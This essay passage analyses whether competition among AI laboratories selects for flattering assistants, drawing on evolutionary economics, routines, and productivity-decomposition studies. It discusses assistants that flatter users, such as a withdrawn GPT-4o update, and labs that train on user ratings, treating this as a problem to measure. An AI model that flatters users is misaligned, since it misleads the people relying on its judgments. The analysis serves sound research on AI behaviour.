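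The weights of a released model are the numbers that a company set by training it. They stay the same until someone trains the model further, and a copy is identical to the original. Nothing in organizational ecology is as inert. If users chose between fixed sets of weights, the differences between them would remain even if the choice took years.

Most people choose a product rather than a particular set of weights, and the company can change the weights without changing the product's name. For example, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update so quickly that users had little time to switch to another product. A company can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt. Selection among weights is more plausible where users pick a particular version and keep it, as when a business builds its software on one version of a model or a hobbyist downloads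 published weights.

Some of a laboratory's training practices are hard to change. A laboratory that has spent billions on data centers and hired hundreds of specialists in neural networks won't soon switch to a completely different technology. Other practices are easy to change, such as the mix of reward signals, which OpenAI altered in one GPT-4o update. Flattery seems to depend heavily on the practices that are easy to change, so structural inertia gives us little reason to expect that a laboratory whose models flatter users will keep producing such models.

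A laboratory can also change its models in a very regular way. In Kelly and Amburgey's study, an airline that had made one kind of strategic change was more likely to make the same kind again, and usually less likely to make other kinds. If laboratories are similar, one that retrains its assistant every month on users' ratings will probably continue to do so. The assistant would then change quickly because the procedure for changing it stayed the same. Competition could select among these procedures if laboratories differ in them for long enough, even though it might not be able to select among the assistants.

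Selection among AI laboratories means that laboratories open and close, or that some gain users at the expense of others. Changes in which laboratory has the most capable model are poor evidence of this. If three laboratories take turns in first place, the lead may change several times a year although none of them has closed and few users have moved. Each laboratory has improved its own models, which is transformational change. Measuring selection would require counting the laboratories that enter and leave, and tracking the user shares of those that remain.

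AI may change too fast for selection to work at one of these levels but not at another. The weights hardly change at all, the assistant that people use may change every few weeks, and the company behind it may last for decades. So a claim about selection at one level depends on how long flattery persists at that level.

### Moving users compared with retraining

Suppose two assistants each have half of all users. One has a flattery score of 0.2 and the other 0.6, so the average score across users is 0.4. In one month, five percent of all users move from the blunter assistant to the more flattering one. The average becomes 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.42, a rise of 0.02.

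If instead nobody switches but both companies retrain their assistants and raise each score by 0.1, the average also rises by 0.1, which is five times as much. For switching to have the same effect, a quarter of all users would have to change assistants. That could take many months, while a company can update its assistant for everyone in a day or two.

Users switching assistants can still matter more than retraining in the long run, because companies sometimes reverse their changes. If both companies raise flattery by 0.1 one month and lower it by 0.1 the next, retraining has no net effect after six months. But if five percent of all users move to the more flattering assistant each month, its share grows from 50% to 80%, and average flattery across users rises by 0.12. All of that rise comes from users switching, even though retraining changed both assistants every month.

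Switching has this effect only because the gap of 0.4 between the assistants persists. Suppose instead that the companies imitate each other, so that the gap halves every month. After six months it is 0.4/64, or about 0.006. The same 30% of users have moved, but they now get almost the same flattery as if they had stayed, so their move raises the average by only 0.3 × 0.006, or about 0.002, compared with 0.12 if the gap had stayed constant.

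The assistants don't strictly have to stay the same for selection to work, although the argument from structural inertia might suggest they do. If both become more flattering at the same rate, the gap remains and users can still choose between them. Selection depends on how long that gap lasts compared with how long users take to switch. Researchers could measure this by scoring several assistants every month and checking whether the most flattering one in January is still the most flattering in July. If July's ranking looks unrelated to January's, and users typically take a year to switch, selection between products can't have much lasting effect on flattery.

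This also complicates Hendrycks's claim that selection is stronger when AI systems adapt quickly. Fast development means more rounds of selection if each new version competes with the old ones for users, which is closer to what happens with models that people download and keep. Chatbots that update automatically are closer to the case where each new version replaces the old one for everyone who uses the product. Fast development then gives users less time to choose between rival products before the differences disappear.

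## Looking for what firms inherit

Competition can select among ways of *making* assistants, rather than among the assistants themselves, only if a laboratory carries something forward from each model to the next. Economists arrived at the same requirement for firms after some of them had argued that markets make firms behave sensibly whatever their managers are thinking.

### Do markets leave only the maximizers?

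Economics textbooks assume that firms maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that this gives a manager no guidance when the future is uncertain. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of ruin, so neither is "the maximum". He proposed that economists look at which firms survive in the market. If thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads and only one road has gas stations, an economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of the drivers planned anything.

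In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, which is much easier than maximizing profit. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. His predictions are about populations of firms. If wages rise, every businessman may truthfully tell an interviewer that he hasn't changed his workforce, and the industry's average use of labor will still fall, because firms that already used less labor now have a cost advantage and more of them survive. Alchian was describing variational change decades before Levins and Lewontin named it.

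Alchian gave luck a large role. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of its first toss no longer leads. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen, though the usual formula gives closer to 80 and 8. So we can't treat a company's long life as evidence of skill until we know how many companies started.

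Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that a firm will prosper and expand when it behaves as a well-informed maximizer would, and will otherwise lose resources, whether its behavior comes from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Economists could therefore go on assuming maximization without looking inside firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) calls this the extreme form of the argument and points out that Alchian claimed only relative superiority. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists hail Alchian's article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of maximization.

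Edith Penrose replied to Alchian in 1952 that the biological analogy left out firms' motive for competing, since people start firms in the hope of profit. Firms can also set out to change their surroundings. And if economists can work out which firms those surroundings favor, managers might work it out too. Her objection anticipates the incentive account of AI, in which companies flatter users because they have noticed that it is profitable.

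Sidney Winter examined the selection argument on its own terms in his doctoral dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that he built simple models of an evolving industry and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

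One of these is that behavior persists. Suppose half the firms in an industry use a good pricing rule and grow by 20% a year, while the other half use a bad one and shrink by 10%. If every firm sticks to its rule, the good rule will cover about 95% of the industry after ten years. If each firm instead chooses its rule by coin toss every year, firms that were lucky last year will be bigger but no more likely than others to choose well this year, so the good rule will always cover half the industry on average. Friedman's argument can therefore work if firms act out of "habitual reaction", but not if they act by "random chance".

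Profitable firms must also expand rather than pay out what they earn, and somebody must try the best rule. Even then, competition tests only the behavior that conditions have required so far. A laboratory could survive ten years of ordinary product launches with a very poor procedure for emergencies.

### When the better firm loses

Persistence is not enough to make the best firm win. The equation behind most models of economic selection, as Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, present it, is

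d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

where *xᵢ* is a firm's market share, *fᵢ* its fitness (in practice its profit rate or competitiveness) and *f̄* the average fitness. Firms above the average gain share and firms below it lose share. If each firm's fitness is constant, the fittest eventually takes the whole market, and average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. But if fitness depends on market share, the process need not maximize anything.

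This could easily happen with AI assistants, because a company with more users has more feedback to train on. Suppose assistant A has a fitness of 0.10 plus 0.2 times its market share, and B has 0.15 plus 0.2 times its share. B would be fitter than A at the same share. But if A starts with 70% of the market, its fitness is 0.24 and B's is 0.21, so A keeps growing and B disappears. B wins only if A starts with less than 62.5%.

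*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes other models in which selection favors weaker firms. In one by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, performance depends on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If luck occasionally takes extreme values, the best performers are increasingly the luckiest firms rather than the most skilled. In another, by William Barnett, institutional protection keeps large organizations alive even when they compete badly, while small ones survive only if they are strong competitors. Barnett predicted that large survivors would be weaker competitors than small ones, and his data supported this.

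### Routines and search

Winter's answer to the problem of persistence came partly from economists and psychologists at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who had watched how large companies set prices and output. Managers mostly followed standard procedures and settled problems locally as they came up, without calculating the best choice each time. The Carnegie group had not built this realistic picture of the firm into a model of competition. Winter and Richard Nelson combined it with Winter's own models of competition, in which he had picked the firms' rules for mathematical convenience.

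In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter use *routine* to mean a regular way of doing things in a firm, such as how a bakery decides how much bread to bake. A routine persists because people repeat what they have practiced and because changing it can reopen old quarrels, so it also works as a truce. AcaWiki's summary of the book describes routines as the genes of the firms in the model. *Search* is whatever a firm does to find a better routine. Profit determines which firms expand, and therefore which routines spread.

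Stoelhorst thinks every Darwinian theory must identify what selection acts on and what success feeds back into. Here, selection acts on the firm, and success feeds back into its routines.

Winter distinguishes a *nominal* routine, the written description of a procedure, from the *true* routine, the pattern people actually repeat. A company's handbook may require three signatures for every launch, while in practice one vice president signs and the other two follow. Market selection can act only on the true routine.

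### The growth model

Nelson and Winter built several computer models. The best known is a model of economic growth, an early version of which appeared in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (1976), written with Herbert Schuette. Every firm makes the same product, and the model repeats these steps each year:

1. **Production.** A firm owns some capital and has one technique, which needs *a* units of labor and *k* units of capital for each unit of output. It always runs at full capacity.
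2. **Profit.** The more labor all the firms want, the higher the wage *w*. With the price of the product set at 1, a firm's return on its capital is (1 − *wa*)/*k*.
3. **Trigger.** A firm that earns at least a target return, 16% in the model, leaves its technique alone. One that earns less starts to search.
4. **Draw.** The searching firm finds a technique at random. If it is innovating, it is more likely to find one close to its own. If it is imitating, it is more likely to find one that already produces a large share of the industry's output. Either way it switches only if the new technique seems to offer a higher return.
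5. **Investment.** Some capital wears out, and the firm spends its profit, after paying dividends, on more.
6. **Entry.** Outsiders with a technique that promises more than the target may join the industry.

In an invented example, firms A and B each own 100 units of capital and need 2 of them per unit of output, so each produces 50 units. A needs 0.6 units of labor per unit of output and B needs 0.7. At a wage of 1, A earns 20% on its capital and B earns 15%, so only B searches. B finds a nearby technique that needs 0.64 units of labor and would earn 18%, and adopts it for next year. If each firm loses 4 units of capital to wear and pays 6 in dividends, A ends the year with 110 units of capital and B with 105.

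As firms expand they need more labor, which raises the wage and pushes returns below the target again, so firms resume their search. A higher wage also changes which techniques pass the test in step 4. At a wage of 1, A's technique earns 20%, while one that needs less labor but more capital (0.5 and 2.6 units) earns 19%. At a wage of 1.2, A's earns 14% and the other 15%. The industry will tend to replace labor with capital as wages rise, just as textbooks predict, although no firm has looked for the best technique available.

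### What the model reproduced

Nelson and Winter compared their simulations with figures for the American economy from 1909 to 1949. Robert Solow had used the same figures in 1957 to show that growth in capital accounts for only a small part of the growth in output per worker. The simulated economies roughly matched the real one in output per worker, capital per worker, wages and the share of income that went to capital. Solow's analysis used a smooth *production function*, an equation that relates a whole economy's output to its labor and capital. Nelson and Winter fitted this kind of equation to the simulated data, and it fitted very well even though their model contains no such function.

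That was a good argument against treating Solow's close fit as proof of his theory, but it applies equally to the evolutionary model, which fits the same few curves. Winter complains in his 2016 essay that economists credit mainstream theory with successes that don't distinguish it from its rivals, and the evolutionary model's success doesn't distinguish it from Solow's either. Nelson and Winter had also calibrated their model to American data beforehand. Silverberg and Verspagen accept that, because nobody has yet found the economy's "genetic code", evolutionary models in general rest on "more or less plausible and heroic assumptions", which economists judge against a limited range of broad facts.

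The fit is even weaker evidence for selection in particular, because the model also contains search. In the example above, the average labor needed per unit of output falls from 0.65 to about 0.62 in a year. Almost all of that fall comes from B's new technique, and only 4% comes from A's faster growth. If B never searched and the wage stayed at 1, A's faster growth would lower the average only to 0.63 in twenty years.

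Selection would matter more with other numbers, especially if the less efficient firm made losses and shrank. But the example shows that a model can include selection and still match history mostly for other reasons. One could test this by rerunning the model with every firm growing at the same rate, whatever its profit. If the simulated curves still resembled the American ones, the match would be evidence that firms search when profits are low, but little evidence about selection.

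Imitation makes change harder to classify, because when one firm copies another's technique, the change counts as transmission among firms but as selection among techniques. Nelson and Winter's theory is about both, but evidence that firms copy profitable techniques doesn't show that unprofitable firms disappear.

### How firmly do routines persist?

Researchers have learned much about routines since 1982, mostly by studying people inside organizations. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan had pairs of people play a cooperative game repeatedly in a laboratory. Winter, who describes the experiment in his 2016 essay, considers it compelling evidence that routines rest on *procedural memory*, which stores skills such as riding a bicycle. The pairs became faster with practice, but their speed depended on how the problem looked as well as on its logic. Unlike perfectly rational players, people with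 a practiced routine treat two versions of the same problem differently.

Gabriel Szulanski asked in 1996 why companies struggle to spread their own best practices between departments. He studied 122 attempted transfers in eight companies, using 271 questionnaires. He found that the main obstacles were that recipients lacked the background to use the practice, nobody fully understood why it worked, and the two departments got on badly. These mattered more than poor motivation, which managers usually blame. Since copying is this difficult inside one company, where nobody is keeping secrets, copying a rival should generally be harder.

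In 2001 Winter and Szulanski studied companies that grow by opening many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. They argued that such a company first has to discover which features of a successful outlet matter, and that it should copy a working example closely before trying to improve on it.

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland questioned in 2003 whether routines are stable enough for this kind of theory. They distinguished people's general idea of a routine, such as "how we hire", from each performance of it. No two performances are identical, and the general idea shifts as people notice what went well, so a routine can change without pressure from competitors. Their article is mainly theoretical, though it draws on fieldwork.

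Selection among firms could still occur. Competition can select between two bakeries based on how they hire, even if each hires slightly differently each time, as long as the difference between the bakeries is larger and lasts longer than the variation within each. Researchers would have to measure both the difference between firms and the variation within them, and a study of one organization can measure only the variation within it.

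In 2005, Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss made a more basic criticism, that "routine" names something at the level of the organization without explaining which individuals do what, or why. Winter replies that a chapter of his book with Nelson describes individual skills and habits, and that these critics never engaged with it. He compares people's skills to pieces in a Lego set from which an organization builds complicated performances. But he agrees that how a routine first forms from these skills is much harder to explain than how it continues.

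Stoelhorst (2008), in *Universal Darwinism from the bottom up*, finds a similar gap in the models. The chapters on behavior inside firms are realistic, but the models reduce all of that behavior to routines. In the models, higher-level search routines change the operating routines, which leaves open what changes the search routines. Adding another level of routines would raise the same question about that level.

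The related idea of *dynamic capabilities*, a firm's ability to rebuild its own skills when conditions change, has been criticized as circular. Winter explains that the standard definition describes what such a capability does rather than what it is. If researchers recognize the capability only by seeing a firm adapt well, they can't use it to explain why the firm adapted well. As with fitness, the remedy is to measure the capability before conditions change.

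### Which findings needed selection?

Nelson, Dosi and colleagues (2018) reviewed the whole research program in the book *Modern Evolutionary Economics*, which covers technology, firms' capabilities, competition within industries, long-run growth and poorer countries' efforts to catch up. Dosi and Nelson (2009) had earlier reviewed the work on technology and competition within industries in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*. The program has clearly been productive, but its findings support different parts of the theory.

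The experiments and field studies of routines are about retention, and their findings would hold even if no firm ever failed. Research on search, or how firms look for new techniques, could also be correct even if competition never removed a firm. Nelson's comparison of innovation in 15 countries, which Winter also discusses, deals with universities, government funding and national policy. It helps explain where firms' options come from, but does little to explain which firms survive.

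The claim that some firms grow at the expense of others *because* their routines are better does need selection. Evidence for it has to cover the growth and failure of many firms. Research on industries where dozens of firms enter and a handful remain comes closest, though a shakeout alone doesn't show which trait the survivors shared.

*History-friendly models* are meant to fill this gap for single industries. Researchers write what historians know about an industry into a simulation and see whether the simulation produces a similar history. In a 1999 model of the computer industry, Franco Malerba, Nelson, Luigi Orsenigo and Winter reproduced the rise of one dominant maker of mainframes, which later entered the market for personal computers without dominating it. They knew this outcome when they built the model, so reproducing it was a weak test.

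The models are more useful for asking what would have happened under different conditions. If a dominant firm no longer emerges once customers can easily change suppliers, its dominance in the model came from lock-in rather than better routines. Real history involves other causes as well. Winter notes that the American government played a part at critical stages in the computer, semiconductor and pharmaceutical industries, so customers alone did not determine which firms did well there.

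As Winter says, the program has influenced research on management, technology and organizations more than economics proper. This is probably because its best-supported findings concern what happens inside firms, which is what those fields study.

### Routines in an AI laboratory

A model's weights are the easiest thing in a laboratory to copy, but they are a product rather than a routine. The closest thing to a routine is a procedure that the laboratory reuses on its next model.

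| Possible routine | Why it might persist | How another laboratory might acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe: the data, the reward signals and the order of the steps | Engineers start from the settings that worked last time | Published papers, staff who change jobs, guesses based on the product |
| Evaluations before launch | The tests are software that engineers can run again | It can copy public tests exactly, but private ones only with help from inside |
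| Release rule: who can stop a launch, and on what evidence | Written policy, and the habits of the people who meet to decide | It can copy the policy, but it can't watch the meetings |

Winter's distinction between nominal and true routines matters most for release rules. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior problems. That promise is a nominal routine. To learn the true one, a researcher would need to know what happened at later launches when testers objected but users were pleased.

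A firm that copies a recipe from outside is likely to make mistakes, for the reasons Szulanski found. Suppose a recipe has ten steps that all matter, and a rival laboratory copies each one correctly 90% of the time. It will get the whole recipe right only about 35% of the time. If a third laboratory copies the rival, and a fourth copies the third, the chance that the original recipe reaches the fourth intact is about 4%. If each step were copied correctly 99% of the time, that chance would be about 74%.

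Errors on this scale can cancel a large advantage. Suppose that laboratories using the recipe inspire 1.5 times as many successors as other laboratories, and that each generation replaces the last. If 35% of the copies are intact, the recipe leaves about 0.5 working successors (1.5 × 0.35) for each one that any other recipe leaves, so it becomes rarer. If 90% are intact, it leaves about 1.4 and spreads. A simple practice such as "reward the model when users press thumbs-up" has far fewer steps to get wrong than a complete recipe, and is probably copied much more reliably.

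A rival firm can also reproduce the flattery without copying the routine behind it, by training its own model on conversations with a flattering assistant. Researchers who recorded only how assistants behave would mistake this for inheritance of the routine.

A study of routines in AI would have to follow as many laboratories as possible through several models each, and record:

- which reward signals each laboratory used, which evaluations it ran, and what evidence decided each launch;
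- where each procedure came from, whether an earlier model, a new employee, a paper or a rival's product;
- how flattering each model was, on the same test throughout;
- how many users, how much revenue and how much outside funding the laboratory had before and after.

Funding belongs on the list because investors can keep a loss-making laboratory growing for years, whereas firms in Nelson and Winter's model pay for growth out of profit. Friedman acknowledged that an unprofitable business could survive on outside resources. Investors then do much of the selecting, and they may care more about a laboratory's scores on tests of ability than about whether its users enjoy being flattered.

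The order of events would help to distinguish selection from imitation and ordinary business sense. If laboratories that train on users' ratings already differ from the rest, grow faster because of that training, and pass the practice on to companies their former staff set up, then competition is selecting a routine. If every laboratory adopts the practice within months of reading the same paper, including those that were growing fastest without it, then differences in growth have contributed little to its spread.

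## Measuring how strongly markets select among firms

Since the early 1990s, economists have measured how much differences in firms' growth contribute to change in manufacturing industries. They mostly study *productivity*, the output a firm gets from its inputs. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour, while *multifactor productivity* also counts machines, buildings and materials as inputs. A more productive firm can undercut its rivals or earn more profit at the same price, so if markets select strongly for any trait, they should select for productivity.

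### Splitting an industry's growth

Suppose firm A has a productivity of 100 and employs 60% of an industry's workers, while firm B has a productivity of 120 and employs the other 40%. The industry's average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 120 = 108. A year later, A has reached 106 with 58% of the workers, and B has reached 126 with 42%. The average is now 0.58 × 106 + 0.42 × 126 = 114.4, a rise of 6.4. Economists split the rise into two parts:

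- The *within* part is each firm's improvement multiplied by its average share over the year: 0.59 × 6 + 0.41 × 6 = 6.0.
- The *between* part is each firm's change in share multiplied by its average productivity: −0.02 × 103 + 0.02 × 123 = 0.4.

The arithmetic is the same as in the Price equation, though economists usually add a third term for entry and exit. A new firm raises average productivity if it is more productive than the industry average, and a closure raises it if the closed firm was less productive than that average.

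Here the shift toward B accounts for only 6% of the growth. If B kept gaining on A at the same rate, it would take 32 years to pass 90% of the industry. By then the shift would have raised the average by about 10, while improvement within the two firms, at 6 a year, would have raised it by 192. Even if B took over the whole industry, the shift could add no more than 12 unless the gap between the firms widened.

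### How the method changes the answer

The split was easy because the two firms improved by the same amount. Suppose instead that A stays at 100, B improves from 120 to 135, and B's share rises from 40% to 50%. The average rises from 108 to 117.5, partly because B gains share and improves at the same time.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compare two ways of handling this. The first keeps the overlap separate. If *s* and *p* are a firm's share and productivity at the start, *P* is the industry's average at the start, and Δ means a change, then for firms that stay in business

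Δ*P* = Σ*s*Δ*p* + Σ(*p* − *P*)Δ*s* + ΣΔ*p*Δ*s*

The three terms are the *within*, *between* and *cross* parts, which are 6.0, 2.0 and 1.5 in this example. Each entrant adds its final share multiplied by its lead over *P*, and each firm that closes subtracts its starting share multiplied by its lead over *P*. The second method uses averages over the period, as in the first example, so it adds half of the cross part to each of the other two, making the within part 6.75 and the between part 2.75.

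Neither method shows whether the 1.5 should be counted as selection. Customers may have moved to B because it had improved, or their new orders may have improved B by keeping its machines busy.

Foster and her coauthors applied both methods to American factories from 1977 to 1987, when multifactor productivity in the average industry grew by about 10%.

| Part | Share of growth, first method | Share of growth, second method |
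|---|---|---|
| Within factories | 48% | 65% |
| Between factories | −8% | 10% |
| Cross | 34% | None |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

Entry and exit account for about a quarter of the growth under either method. But the contribution of surviving factories that gained or lost share could be negative, about a tenth of the growth, or about a quarter of it, depending on the method and on which component includes the cross term.

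Foster and colleagues prefer the first method in principle, but it is more sensitive to errors in the data. If a factory overstates its output one year, both its productivity and its share of output appear to rise, and the cross part includes a gain that didn't happen. Averaging reduces this problem.

The result also depends on how size is measured. American steel mills raised their output per hour by about 30% over the decade while cutting jobs. In 1980 the average steelworker worked at a mill with 7,000 workers, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. When Foster and her coauthors measured size by hours worked, the cross part for steel was −23%. This doesn't show that the mills that improved lost business, because a mill that makes the same steel with fewer people shrinks by this measure even if it keeps all its customers.

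The time span can matter even more. Suppose every firm in an industry has a productivity of 100. A firm with a fifth of the workers closes, and an equally productive newcomer of the same size takes its place. Over the next ten years the newcomer improves to 130 and no other firm changes, so the average rises from 100 to 106. A researcher who splits the growth year by year and adds up the results will credit all 6 points to improvement within firms. A researcher who compares only the first year with the last will credit all 6 to entry, because the newcomer wasn't there at the start.

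In the American data, factories that opened during a single year employed about 1% of workers at the end of that year, while those that opened during a decade employed 26% at the end of the decade. Older entrants are more productive, partly because weak ones have closed and partly because the survivors have learned. Measuring over a longer span therefore captures more of the effect of selection, but it also counts some gains from learning as gains from entry.

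The results also change with the business cycle. For 1977 to 1982, a period that ended in a deep slump, the within part is −9% by the first method and about 50% by the second. Using the second method, Foster and her coauthors found that shifts among surviving factories contributed more in downturns, as did entry and exit, so markets seem to select more strongly then.

### Do more productive firms grow faster?

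The between part measures selection only indirectly, because it doesn't show how well a firm's productivity predicts its growth. Two studies of European and American firms tested that relationship directly.

In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues followed manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They compared firms within narrow industries, such as footwear or machine tools. More productive firms had clearly higher profit margins, but sales growth was only weakly related to either productivity or profit margins. In 2007, Alex Coad had tested whether more profitable firms grow faster, an idea he called "growth of the fitter", and found no robust link between French firms' profits and their later growth.

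The working paper says that productivity typically explains less than 5% of the variation in growth. It gets this figure by treating its measure as a fraction of the variation that its model explains. However, the formula in the paper divides by all the variation in growth, and its results average 12% in Italy and 13% in France. By that formula, the link between productivity and growth is modest rather than negligible. The link is weaker over longer periods, falling to 3 or 4% when Bottazzi and colleagues averaged each firm's figures over four or five years.

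They also found that productivity persists much more than growth does. A productive firm tends to stay productive, but a firm that grew 10 percentage points faster than usual one year grew, on average, only about 2 points faster the next. If lasting productivity were the main cause of growth, the same firms would keep growing fast.

The study has a serious limitation as a test of selection. Selection depends on lasting differences between firms, but the study's statistical method compares each firm with its own average over the years. If one firm is always 20% more productive than its rivals and always grows faster, the method attributes the faster growth to unexplained features of the firm rather than to its productivity.

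*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) corrects for this by including each firm's average productivity. It covers 36,144 manufacturers in four countries between 2000 and 2007. The table shows results for the median industry in each country.

| Country | Share of productivity growth from shifts between firms | Variation in yearly sales growth that productivity explains | Variation in average growth over several years that productivity explains |
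|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% | About 10% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% | About 15% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% | About 10% |
| United States | 9% | 15% | About 15% |

In the French case, a forecaster who knew nothing about individual firms would typically misjudge a firm's growth by about 20 percentage points. Productivity data would reduce the typical error to about 18 points.

Selection was no stronger in Britain and America than in France, although their markets are reputed to be freer. Its strength didn't depend much on the industry either. In textiles, for example, shifts between firms contributed 57% of productivity growth in France but reduced growth in the other three countries.

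Dosi and colleagues then separated a firm's level of productivity from changes in it, and found that the changes accounted for nearly all of the link between productivity and sales growth. If a firm became 10% more productive, its sales typically grew by an extra 2% that year. If it stayed at the new level, it got no further benefit the next year. The models of selection in the last section instead predict that a firm with a lasting advantage will gain share year after year.

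Even the extra 2% may not come from selection. A factory that receives a large order and fills it without hiring anyone will sell more and produce more per worker in the same year. Dosi and his coauthors checked whether past growth predicted later productivity, but that check can't rule out growth raising productivity within the same year.

These small percentages don't rule out slow, steady selection, as long as some firms' advantages last for decades. Suppose half the firms in an industry have a lasting advantage that makes them grow 2 percentage points faster a year, while luck moves every firm's growth by about 20 points. The advantage then explains only about 0.25% of the variation in any year's growth. Yet after 35 years, the firms with the advantage will be about twice as large as the others on average, because the advantage compounds while luck averages out.

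### Badly run firms that survive

Another way to judge how strongly markets select is to look at the differences in productivity they have failed to remove. Chad Syverson found that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Other researchers find that factories near the top of their industry tend to stay there, so these gaps last.

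Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009) estimated that manufacturing productivity would be 30–50% higher in China and 40–60% higher in India if capital and labor shifted from inefficient factories to efficient ones until they were distributed as efficiently as in the United States. This suggests that selection is weaker where taxes, regulations or state banks protect inefficient firms. Their method treats differences in what factories earn from their inputs as signs of distortion. In *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017) question whether those differences really measure distortion.

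Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen studied why some firms are more productive than others. For a 2007 paper, their interviewers asked managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in America, Britain, France and Germany about 18 practices, such as how they set targets and whom they promote. Better-managed firms were more productive, and very badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak or where a family had passed control to the eldest son.

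The result on competition fits a selection account and an incentive account equally well. Strong competition may force badly run firms to close, or it may scare managers into running them better. Distinguishing the two would require following the same firms for years to see whether the badly run ones closed or improved.

Bloom and other colleagues later ran an experiment with large textile firms in India, giving some of them free management consulting. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners hadn't made these improvements earlier because they hadn't known about them or hadn't believed they would pay. Better-managed rivals hadn't driven these firms out either. Owners trusted only close male relatives with important decisions, so a shortage of such relatives could keep a well-run firm from growing enough to take over the market.

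### Where selection looks stronger

The best evidence of strong selection comes from retail. In 2006, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan reported that almost all the growth in American retail labor productivity during the 1990s came from more productive stores opening and much less productive ones closing. A large part of the gain came from new outlets of national chains replacing single-store businesses.

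This effect is much larger than in manufacturing, but its meaning depends on the unit. A chain's 500th store is a new entrant if we count stores, but growth of an existing business if we count companies. Either way, shoppers are moving from one business to another, so it is still selection. The chains also copied a formula that had worked elsewhere, so this is a good example of selection spreading a routine.

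The studies of growth also miss part of selection because they mostly examine surviving firms. Dosi and his coauthors couldn't tell whether a firm had closed or had merely stopped supplying data. But several American studies have found that factories with low productivity are more likely to close, even after allowing for size and age. Markets may therefore remove the worst firms fairly reliably while doing little to select among the rest.

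Selection may also act on a trait other than the one economists measure. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American factories that make nearly uniform products, such as concrete, ice and sugar, so they could count physical output instead of dollars. Most studies have to measure output in dollars, so a firm that charges more looks more productive.

Suppose one bakery makes 110 loaves per worker and sells them for $1.00 each, while another makes 100 and sells them for $1.20. The first produces more per worker, but the second takes in more revenue per worker ($120 instead of $110) and will look more productive in most data. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that factories with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices. Survival depended on profitability, and demand for a factory's product affected it more than physical efficiency did. New factories also charged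 less than old ones, so the usual measures understate how much entrants contribute to productivity growth.

This result shows that one can't infer weak selection from a weak link with productivity alone. But it doesn't fully explain the European results, because among surviving firms in Italy and France, profit margins also predicted growth poorly.

Dosi and his coauthors suggest another reason why selection might look weaker than it is. The industries they study are broad, and a buyer choosing a Fiat 500 isn't considering a Ferrari. If each firm competes in a small part of its industry, comparing it with the whole industry will hide much of the competition. They also found signs of stronger selection among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones, especially in Britain and America.

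Foster, Grim and colleagues applied several newer methods and found with each that shifts of resources contributed significantly to productivity growth, although the size of the contribution varied. So the evidence does not support the view that markets hardly select at all. In manufacturing, improvement within firms usually contributes more than shifts among surviving firms. Entry and exit matter more over longer periods, and they can dominate, as in retail.

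### Do corporations evolve?

Even strong selection among firms might not produce anything new. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that corporations are selected but do not evolve in the Darwinian sense. He rejects the idea that Darwinian evolution must continue wherever there is competition. The writer he was answering had claimed that limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics are enough for selection pressure, and Yudkowsky asks in reply how *much* pressure there is.

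He compares corporations to stars, which undergo subset selection like the pebbles on the beach. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be in the sky at any given time, but long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to new ones. Bankrupt corporations also disappear, and their successors inherit little, because much of a company's character depends on its leaders and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission".

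The argument depends on how quickly inheritance fades. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent distinctive, a company four generations later would keep only about 6% of what distinguished the first, and most of what selection had achieved before then would be lost. Cells copy DNA with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations that Yudkowsky says it needs to spread, and later genes can then build on it.

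Yudkowsky also considers how much information selection can supply. If half the firms in an industry fail, selection supplies one *bit* of information, the amount needed to pick one of two equal groups. Ten such rounds would leave one firm in 1,024 and supply ten bits. But a design that depends on 100 yes-or-no choices needs 100 bits, so bankruptcies could contribute only a small part of it. He concludes that people design the complex features of corporations and that the market then adds a handful of bits.

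Schwesinger (2013) argues in *Natural and Economic Selection* that the bare principles of variation, selection and inheritance explain little about the actual course of evolution, and that economists should therefore study where variants come from. He bases this view on research into how genes control the growth of embryos. An organism's existing structure limits the variants that natural selection can work on, and no fundamentally new animal body plan has appeared for hundreds of millions of years.

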